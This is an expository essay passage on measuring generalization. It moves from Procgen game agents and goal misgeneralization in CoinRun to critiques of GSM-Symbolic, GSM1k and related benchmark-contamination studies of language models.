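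Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes comparing an agent's scores on practised and new levels with those of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. In Heist, his agents scored 2.88 on new levels after 8 million steps, while random play scored 3.15, a difference well within chance. Longer training on 200 levels, for 25 million steps, raised the score on practised levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but didn't change the score on new levels. The agents had apparently learned a good deal about their 200 levels but nothing useful about Heist in general. This is an unusually clear case of overfitting to instances, though Keshari trained for a fairly short time, with only a few runs per game, and a longer run might do better.

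His other finding concerns how the agent chooses its actions. A trained network gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw an action according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the same agents scored 5.93 with drawn actions and 0.60 with the most probable ones, while random play scored 1.17. One possible reason is that an agent without randomness can repeat the same failing move forever, and one of the competition teams reported agents that got stuck this way. The choice can therefore put the same agent well above or below random play, yet it often goes unmentioned. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects, and nine of the eleven that test on new levels never set the rule explicitly at the point of testing.

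### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that solves 98% of new levels, as the best CoinRun agents did, can't be relying on memorised levels, but it may still be relying on something the generator does in every level. The test wouldn't reveal this, since its levels come from the same generator.

CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles will score just as well as one that looks for the coin. The Procgen paper gives a hint of how much this regularity helps an agent. To find the score that an agent can get trivially, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see the screen. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, they put this score at 5, so a blind agent gets the coin in about half the levels.

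In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained sighted agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, ten times as many levels as it takes to close the gap in most Procgen games. To test what the agents had learned, they then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

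Added difficulty doesn't explain this failure well, because the agents still got past the monsters and saws and reached the right-hand wall, as they had needed to do in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

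A moved coin is sometimes still in the agent's path, so the raw score can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a proposed remedy, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moves right, jumping or ducking at random, got the coin in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a policy that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than that policy did, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

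The coin used to lie beside a wall, so the agents might have learned to run to the wall rather than to move right. To test this, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going through it.

PPO also trains a "critic", which predicts future reward, alongside the part of the network that chooses actions. The critic's predictions were highest at the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The two parts had learned different regularities from the same levels, and neither had learned to rely on the coin.

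Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. Adding more levels with the coin in its usual place could not have had the same effect, because an agent can earn a reward for telling "get the coin" apart from "go right" only when the coin is somewhere else.

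It is harder to say how much variety an agent needs. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. Maze required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version of that game in which the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position over a larger area around the corner helped, but agents kept using its location as a cue until the area was quite large.

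A regularity can cause trouble even if it doesn't hold in every move of a game. In a version of Heist, agents got a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

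Whether these agents overfitted depends on the target skill, as with Sudoku. One could fairly object that they did nothing wrong, since running right earned full reward in training and nothing in the levels showed that the designers cared about the coin instead. If the skill is finding coins, the agents have overfitted to the generator, and no test on ordinary CoinRun levels could have revealed it.

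Moving one object is a narrow change, and the experimenters picked it because they suspected a particular shortcut. Levels that people design independently are a broader test. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained agents on generated levels of a few classic games and also tested them on human-designed levels. According to Cobbe and colleagues, it showed that success on the human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator made the training levels. This comes much closer to measuring the generator gap directly than anything in Procgen.

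### From game agents to language models

These numbers don't carry over to language models. A Procgen agent has to learn from pixels what a wall is and that monsters kill before it can learn to play well, and learning all this may take 10,000 levels. A language model can already read and can usually add, so it might need only a handful of instances of the bouncy-ball template to solve the rest, with or without understanding them. A small instance gap is therefore easier to achieve on word problems than in CoinRun, and is weaker evidence of skill.

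The agent with 100 CoinRun levels also played each one roughly 20,000 times, whereas in DeepSeek-AI's training run the model made 16 attempts at a question each time it came up. Memorising individual instances is a less obvious danger in that kind of training, at least if there are many questions.

In CoinRun, the agent also gets no instructions. Only the reward distinguishes the coin from the scenery, and it does so very poorly in ordinary levels. A word problem, by contrast, states its question, and a language model was trained on many other texts that use "how many" in its usual sense. This should make shortcuts less likely, but it can't rule them out.

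Procgen provides little evidence about training on many generators together. Its standard protocol trains a separate agent for each game, so it can't show whether training on 15 games would help with the sixteenth. Zeng and colleagues' result with 400 generators is more relevant to that question.

The point about regularities does apply to language models, because it doesn't depend on pixels or on the kind of network. The blind agent result also suggests an easy check for word problems, which is to delete the question, leave the numbers, and measure how often the model still gives the expected answer. A model that often gives it has learned which questions the generator usually produces.

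The moved-coin experiment is much harder to repeat with large language models. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one GPU, so they could train a series of agents that differed only in how often the coin moved. Training a large language model from scratch that many times would be far too expensive. Most researchers instead take a finished model, whose training history is largely unknown, and change the questions.

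## Changing the names and numbers in school maths problems

The best-known experiment of this kind is GSM-Symbolic. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave 25 language models 100 of the original GSM8K questions and 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions. They took this as a sign that current models imitate solutions from their training data and can't genuinely reason. The claim got millions of views online, according to Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, who wrote a detailed critique of it.

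### The experiment

Twenty-one of the models were open models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The other four were from OpenAI. Each of the 50 new sets contains one question made from each template, so its 100 questions match the 100 originals one for one. Twenty-three of the 25 models always chose the most likely next word, so they would give the same answer each time they got the same question, and their scores could change only because the questions did.

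The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | 100 original questions | Average of the 50 new sets | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 11.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | −0.6 |
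| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues count 21 of the 25 models as doing better on the original problems, but their full results show 22 if GPT-4o's 0.1-point lead is included. Scores also varied from one new set to the next. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher.

The team then changed only the names (of people, places, foods and currencies), only the numbers, or both. Scores stayed fairly close to those on the original problems when only the names changed. They fell further and varied more when only the numbers changed, and more still when both did. This pattern fits memorisation, because a recalled answer is still right if Sophie becomes Maria but wrong if the numbers change. It also fits ordinary arithmetic mistakes, which depend much more on the numbers than on the names.

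The drop in this experiment is an instance gap, since it compares published questions with fresh instances of the same templates. It doesn't measure how well a model solves problems from unfamiliar templates. A model that had learned only the subtraction trick would solve Sophie's version and every new version of the toy problem equally well, so its instance gap on that template would be zero. A large drop also wouldn't show that a model had overfitted to this generator, because Mirzadeh and colleagues built it to test models that already existed.

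Their argument against genuine reasoning needs three premises:

1. Models really do worse on the new versions than on the originals.
2. The new versions are no harder, because the steps that solve them are the same.
3. If a model does worse on questions that are no harder, the best explanation is that it imitates solutions from its training data.

Critics have challenged all three, along with the paper's recurring idea that a model's scores shouldn't vary so much between sets.

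### How much variation to expect

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied at all, since the sets differ only in names and numbers. Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the variation would be surprising only if language models never made arithmetic mistakes.

If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution are on average about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the model's best and worst scores on 50 sets would differ by about 18 points by chance alone. Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 79% and 82%, had smaller spreads of 12 and 15 points.

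They are smaller because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates, some of which are much easier than others. If the model solves template t with probability p_t, the variance of its score is the sum of p_t(1 − p_t) over the 100 templates. A template that the model always or never solves adds nothing to this sum. For example, a model that always solved 60 templates and solved the other 40 half the time would also average 80%. Its score would have a variance of 40 × 0.25 = 10, a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and an expected spread of about 14 points, close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

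In a later version of their paper, they object to treating a model's answers as coin tosses. A pupil who can do all grade-school maths but no high-school maths will get 10 out of 20 every time on a test with ten questions of each kind. Similarly, they argue, someone who has truly understood a template should get it right every time. They show that Gemma2-9B doesn't do this even when only the names change, so larger numbers can't be the reason.

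These models do fall well short of an ideal solver. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found further evidence of this when they reran the experiment on 20 of the open models. For each model, they counted the templates on which it was right every time or wrong every time. An ideal solver would score 100. Gemma-2-27B, the largest model, scored 56, and Gemma-7B scored 10.

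Getting some versions of a problem right and others wrong shows that a model is unreliable, but not why. Someone who understands the problem perfectly but slips in one calculation out of twenty will also be inconsistent. The spread in scores between sets of altered problems is therefore weak evidence of imitation, and the argument depends mainly on the drop in scores from the original problems to the altered ones.

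### Is the drop real?

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score by more than chance would explain. The drop was statistically significant for nearly every model, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as the exceptions. However, the test assumes the original score is exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. If those questions happen to suit a model, its average on new sets will be lower, and drawing more new sets will only measure the difference more precisely.

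Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test instead, which treats both scores as samples. They called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference. Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the new versions, while Llama3-8B did better.

Two of these four results are doubtful, because the published table gives each of five base models the same average on the new questions as the version its developer trained to follow instructions. Gemma-7B and its instruction-following version, for instance, both have 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. When Długosz and colleagues tested the two separately, the base model scored 47.7% on the new questions and the instruction-following version scored 22.8%. In all five pairs, the shared average is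 closer to their result for the instruction-following version, so that version's score was most likely entered in both rows. Gemma-7B's apparent drop of 24 points, the biggest in the experiment, is therefore probably a mistake. Llama3-8B's apparent gain of almost 14 points is probably a mistake too, since that model did about 8 points worse on the new questions in the repeat experiment.

Fisher's test, on the other hand, makes the drop look less certain than it is. It doesn't account for each new question sharing a template with one of the originals, so it overestimates the effect of luck. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the new sets. If the questions had nothing in common, a score on 100 of them would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and a drop of 7.9 points would be just short of significant. But scores on the 50 new sets had a standard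 deviation of only 3.0 points. If the originals were an ordinary set from the same templates, a score as high as 87% would occur only about once in 240 sets.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested the models as a group. Models from the same family are too similar to count as separate evidence, so they chose seven, one from each family. The version on ICLR Blogposts gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047 with the largest recent model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest. This is weak evidence of a general drop. In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but defend their own assumptions.

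The 2026 paper handles the templates better, because Długosz and colleagues had the models' answers to every question. For each model, they fitted this equation:

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + u_t + b × V

P is the probability of a correct answer. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The random effect u_t lets each template t have its own difficulty, and b is the effect of using a new version. To see how much b depends on which questions were in the test, the researchers redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation each time.

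By this method, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. (A simpler way of fitting the same equation found ten significant changes.) Eight is many more than the one or so false alarms expected in 20 tests if no model's performance had really changed. After a standard correction for running many tests, however, only Phi-2's result remained significant.

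The other models may have got worse too. A hundred original questions are too few to detect a drop of 3 or 4 points reliably, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions. The exception, Mistral-7B-v0.3, gained 2.5 points. If each model's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest, at least 19 would fall in only about one in 50,000 experiments. But the results weren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the new ones, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones, whether or not it had ever seen GSM8K.

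### Are the new versions harder?

The toy template suggests that the new numbers are larger than the originals, because all its totals and answers are larger than Sophie's. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of larger numbers by giving two models plain sums, such as 147 + 562, and measuring how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. They then applied the results to the three calculations in the toy problem.

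The template's number ranges made little difference to Llama3-8B-instruct, which would get all three calculations right 98.2% of the time with those ranges and 99.0% of the time with ranges closer to the original numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 82.1% and 86.6%. This 4.5-point difference is most of that model's 5.9-point drop in the full experiment.

This is an estimate for one template, and it probably overstates the problem. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88% of the original questions, which take between two and eight steps. That score would be unlikely if the model failed 13% of the time on three easy additions. Models seem to calculate more accurately when they write out a worked solution than when they are asked only for a sum.

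In the current version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of numbers. They tried to keep the numbers close to the originals, and they report that two of their models add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also extracted the equations that the instruction-following version of Gemma2-9B wrote in its solutions and checked whether both sides were equal. The equations were correct 98.9% of the time for the original problems and 98.3% of the time for the new versions.

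The 0.6-point difference in accuracy on each calculation compounds over a problem, because the model has to get every step right. If a problem needs four calculations and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.989⁴, or 95.7%, on the originals and 0.983⁴, or 93.4%, on the new versions. The paper's figures therefore suggest that arithmetic errors account for only about 2 of the 8 points by which this model's score fell.

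Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the original questions with those in the new versions. The numbers in the new versions were clearly larger. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given size was up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

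To estimate how the size of the numbers affects accuracy, they gave each question a score, γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Sophie's question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its γ is 5.1. Maria's contains 47, 22, 63 and 252, which gives 7.2. They then added γ to the equation, so that b would measure only the part of the drop that the size of the numbers doesn't explain.

The next table shows the eight models whose performance changed significantly. The odds ratio is the odds of a right answer, P/(1 − P), on the new version of a template divided by the odds on the original version. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the new version halves the odds.

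| Model | Originals | New versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma-2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
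| Gemma-7B-instruct | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Długosz and colleagues correctly conclude that larger numbers account for the significance in half of the cases, but this does not mean that larger numbers account for the whole drop. In the four models where the drop is no longer significant, the odds ratio is still well below 1. Allowing for number size removed about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini and only about a fifth in Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B-instruct, measured on the logarithmic scale of the equation. The rest of the drop could be luck, or a real effect too small to detect with 100 original questions.

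γ is also a crude measure. It ignores fractions and decimals, and it makes no distinction between adding two numbers and dividing one by the other. The new versions may therefore be harder in ways that the analysis misses.

The two sides also disagree about whether an arithmetic mistake is a failure of reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two tasks: turning the text into a series of calculations and carrying them out. They count only the first as reasoning, and Długosz and colleagues take a similar view. Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that people with pen and paper rarely get such simple calculations wrong.

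Choosing the steps and doing the arithmetic may not be fully separate tasks for a language model. Długosz and colleagues cite work on GSM-Ranges, a 2025 variant of GSM8K with a wide range of numbers, in which larger numbers often disrupted a model's choice of steps as well as its arithmetic. This matters less for the question of overfitting. If a model does worse because the numbers are bigger, the cause is added difficulty, which would affect it even if it had never seen the original questions.

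### Is copying the best explanation?

If a model has memorised the originals, its score on them should depend partly on recognising a familiar format. Długosz and colleagues tested this by changing the eight worked examples before each question. The standard examples tell the model to think step by step and end with a fixed phrase. One alternative rewords the solutions, and another divides them into sections for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. In two more, the model writes a short Python program, which a computer runs to do the arithmetic.

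The table gives the results for five models. Each cell shows the score on the original problems, followed by the score on the new versions.

| Model | Standard examples | Reworded | With sections | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 |
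| Gemma-2-9B | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1 | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 |

Długosz and colleagues attribute Phi-2's 20-point drop to weak arithmetic, and the details support this explanation. The drop disappeared when the model wrote programs, because its score on the new versions rose by 27 points while its score on the originals barely changed. If memorised answers had caused the drop, the unfamiliar format should have lowered the score on the originals to the level of the new versions. Phi-2 evidently set up the right calculations in most cases. It also left many questions unanswered under the standard format, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with either arithmetic or memory.

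Their explanation for Gemma-2B is less convincing. They suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, and that a list of the given facts helps. The drop did disappear when the examples had sections, but mainly because the score on the originals fell to 12%, from 21% with the reworded examples. A helpful list should have raised that score. With so few right answers, luck could explain much of the change.

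By contrast, Llama-3-8B's scores collapsed on both kinds of question when the format of the worked solutions changed, and it often gave no answer at all. Długosz and colleagues compare this to a person trying to do two things at once, since the model had to follow an unfamiliar format while solving a problem. The format of a test can cause a low score, but that doesn't explain why this model did worse on the new versions under the standard format.

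The remaining two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, did significantly worse on the new versions only with the standard examples, and the size of the numbers didn't explain the drop. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues can find is that these models reproduce patterns from their training data, so they think Mirzadeh and colleagues may be right about these two of the 20 models.

This is an argument by elimination, and some alternatives remain. The drop with the reworded examples wasn't significant for either model, but there may still be one, since scores fell by 5.5 points for Gemma-2-9B and 4.3 for Mathstral-7B. With sections, Gemma-2-9B did 10 points better on the new versions and 3 points better on the originals. It looks more like the model can solve the new versions but needs the right format than like it depends on remembered answers. Długosz and colleagues say that they can't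 rule out an extreme sensitivity to formatting.

Even if both models do rely on learned patterns, it isn't clear what this implies about reasoning. A model may have memorised a particular answer, which is contamination. Or it may have learned a general method from thousands of similar problems and apply it less reliably when the numbers are unusual, which most people would still call learning. Comparing original questions with new versions can't distinguish these cases very well, and nobody in this dispute had access to the training data that might settle it.

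### Writing new questions instead

Paying people to write a new test is a more expensive way to look for memorisation. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this at Scale AI in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, all written by people without help from language models. Because the problems have new structures as well as new numbers, a drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k can include both an instance gap and a template gap.

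Zhang and colleagues did more than Mirzadeh and colleagues to match the difficulty of GSM8K. They asked writers for problems with a particular number of steps and gave them three GSM8K problems of that length as examples. A second person solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of the first 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check. The answers still tended to be larger than those in GSM8K, so the team discarded more problems until the answers in the two sets were similar in size.

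They then checked the match in several ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked which was the odd one out. People were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test may be very slightly easier.
- Two older language models, which Zhang and colleagues considered free of contamination by GSM8K, did about equally well on both. This check isn't very informative, since such weak models solve few problems of either kind.

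Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Since the new problems aren't noticeably harder, the drops are better evidence of memorisation than those in GSM-Symbolic.

There is also some direct evidence that models had seen the test questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test, which should be higher if the model has seen it before. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. The relationship is far from perfect, so exposure to the test questions probably explains only part of the drops. Models may also have trained on close imitations of GSM8K.

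Phi-2 was tested in all three studies. Its accuracy was 6% lower on GSM1k, 12 points lower on the new versions in the original GSM-Symbolic experiment, and 20 points lower in the repeat. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different worked examples. But if Phi-2 had trouble with GSM-Symbolic mainly because it had memorised the original questions, one would expect at least as large a drop on GSM1k, whose problems it had never seen in any form. The smaller drop fits better with the explanation that Phi-2 struggled with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

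Phi-2 also solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. A model can memorise part of a test and still have much of the ability the test measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had no drop for the same reason. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone. More probably, a model that can already solve such problems gains nothing from having seen them.

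### Turning competition problems into programs

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) applied templates to MATH, a harder benchmark that includes problems from mathematics competitions. It rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems as short programs, each a small task generator.

One of the original problems is to find the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of the letters of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. For a word with L letters and two E's, the answer is (L − 2)/L, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters containing exactly two E's, so a recalled answer of 5/7 is usually wrong. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

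Srivastava and colleagues report a "reasoning gap" of 58% to 80% for the models they tested. The gap is the percentage of a model's original score that it loses when a problem counts as solved only if the model solves the original and all three new versions. These figures are therefore not directly comparable to the drops of a few points in GSM-Symbolic.

For example, suppose a model solves half of the original problems and has an 80% chance of solving each new version of a problem it solved. Its chance of solving all three new versions is 0.8³, or 51%, so its score falls from 50% to 25.6%, a reasoning gap of 49%. On any one set of new versions, its score would fall only to 40%, or by less if it also solved some problems it had failed before. On the same assumptions, a reasoning gap of 58% corresponds to a 75% chance of solving each new version, and a gap of 80% to a 58% chance.

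Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as full memorisation. But a model that had memorised nothing and got each question right half the time, at random, would solve 50% of the originals and only 6.25% of the problems in all four versions, a gap of 87.5%. The measure therefore can't separate memorisation from unreliability. The team also tested the models without asking for step-by-step solutions, and expected the gaps to shrink with better prompts.

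Rewriting the problems produced a test of contamination. A few of the published answers in MATH are wrong or oddly written, and a model that reproduces them may have seen them before. For example, the equation √(3x + 6) = x + 2 has two solutions, −2 and 1, but the published answer is only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found models that matched the published answers on such questions but not on corrected new versions. A model could also give the equation's published answer without having seen it, because squaring both sides and dividing by x + 2 loses the solution −2. It is more suspicious when a model copies odd wording, such as a published answer that ends with "square inches" although the question asks only for a number in terms of π.

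Zhang and colleagues criticize these programs more generally because new values only produce variations on existing problems, which cover a tiny part of the problems one could ask. Their human-written test covers more, but it can't supply new questions on demand.

### Since 2024

The strongest models make so few errors on these tests that an instance gap is detectable only if it is large relative to the number of errors. GPT-4o already scored 95% on both the original and new versions in 2024. Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from the 2024 list, and warn that their findings may not apply to the most advanced models.

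Newer variants of GSM8K tend to change more than the original experiment did. Besides GSM-Ranges, Długosz and colleagues list GSM-Identity (2026), which rewrites problems in mathematically equivalent ways. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, which caused much larger drops in accuracy than changing names and numbers.

The GSM-Symbolic templates are also public now, along with the questions generated from them, so anyone can generate practice questions. A model trained on these would probably have no instance gap. Srivastava and colleagues chose to keep their programs private and release only new sets of questions.

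## Adding sentences and changing the solution method

A tester has to change more than the numbers to catch a model that has learned only a template's formula. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this in 2024 by adding clauses that make a problem harder, and sentences that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Longer problems

The P1 questions have one extra clause and the P2 questions have two. In the phone-call problem described earlier, P1 adds a third rate that starts after 25 minutes, and P2 also adds a discount on bills above $10. An easier set, M1, has one clause fewer than the standard questions. Without the cheaper rate after ten minutes, the 60-minute call costs 60 × $0.60, or $36.

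| Model | M1 | Standard | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemma2-9B-instruct | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 79.5% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% |

For the smaller models, accuracy tends to drop more with each step up in difficulty. Gemma2-9B loses 5 points, then 11, then 26. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that these growing drops fit their view that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, because the number of reasoning steps grows only linearly.

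The acceleration needs explaining. If a model were equally likely to slip at every step, each new step would lower its score by less than the one before, because fewer right answers would be left to lose. Arithmetic errors aren't the main cause. The P2 version of the phone call problem takes about nine calculations, and 97.1% of the equations Gemma2-9B wrote for P2 problems were correct. At that rate it would get all nine right 77% of the time, far above its score of 41.8%.

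But the added steps are also harder to find. In P1, the solver has to notice that the second rate now lasts only 15 minutes instead of the rest of the call. In P2, the solver has to compare the bill with a threshold before deducting anything. A pupil who reasons well might also get these problems wrong. And if falling scores are evidence of pattern matching, o1-preview's steady scores should be evidence against it.

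Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether practice on P1 helps with P2. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 P1 questions from 50 templates, none of which were in the test. The model got slightly better at P1 and worse at P2. Putting worked P1 problems in the prompt didn't help with P2 either.

This experiment is the closest GSM-Symbolic comes to testing for overfitting to a generator, because here the researchers chose the model's training data. The model was trained on about 200 instances of each template and improved on P1 templates it had never seen, so it learned something more general than 50 formulas. However, what it learned did not extend to problems with one more clause.

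Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that more training data won't improve reasoning, but one small model and 50 templates are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Training on a narrow set of questions can also damage a model's other abilities. If Phi-3.5 had got worse at ordinary GSM8K problems as well, we could learn little about P1 in particular from the lower P2 score. Training the model on some P2 templates would have been another useful comparison, since it might be unable to learn such problems at all.

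### The kiwi problem

The other set of questions, GSM-NoOp, contains statements that require no operation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

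Every model did worse on these questions. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the standard GSM-Symbolic questions to 63.1%, and o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini scored only 18%, 63 points below its score on the standard questions. The paper describes Phi-3-mini's result as a drop of over 65%, which is roughly how many points it fell from its GSM8K score.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to make the task easier by replacing the usual eight worked examples with eight worked versions of the test question, which had different numbers and no extra sentence. Accuracy hardly changed. They also tried eight examples from other NoOp questions, whose solutions ignored the irrelevant sentence. Llama3-8B did no better with these, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

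The first of these results fits poorly with the claim that models copy solutions. The eight examples contained the complete method, so a model that copied it with the new numbers would have ignored the small kiwis and got the right answer. The models that failed departed from that method to use the extra number. In exceptions that Mirzadeh and colleagues call very notable, some models that were much weaker on ordinary questions did significantly better with the eight versions, perhaps because they were copying.

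If a learned habit caused the drop, that habit is broader than any one template. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems included only information needed for the solution. A model could learn from such problems to assume that every number is needed, and this assumption would help it on GSM8K and on every standard GSM-Symbolic question.

### Do the added sentences really make no difference?

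All this assumes that a good solver would ignore the added sentences. In some of the published examples, that assumption is clearly right. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and got $261.90.

In a less clear example, a customer buys ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins"? The official answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, so a person might well assume that the donation was relevant.

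Researchers who informally repeated the experiment in March 2026 tried to separate the two kinds of sentence. The original NoOp questions had never been released, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distracting sentence for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, with the three published examples as a guide. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 945 usable questions that resulted, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment.

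Next, they had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, label each added sentence as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labeled only 117 of the 945 sentences as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the tested models did at most about 2 points worse than without the added sentence, a difference that chance could easily explain.

One sentence that passed offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. One that failed said that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. That could change the total, and a model that took it into account would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

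The GPT-4o result is especially useful because the version tested was current when the original paper came out, so better training since 2024 can't explain why it handled the audited questions.

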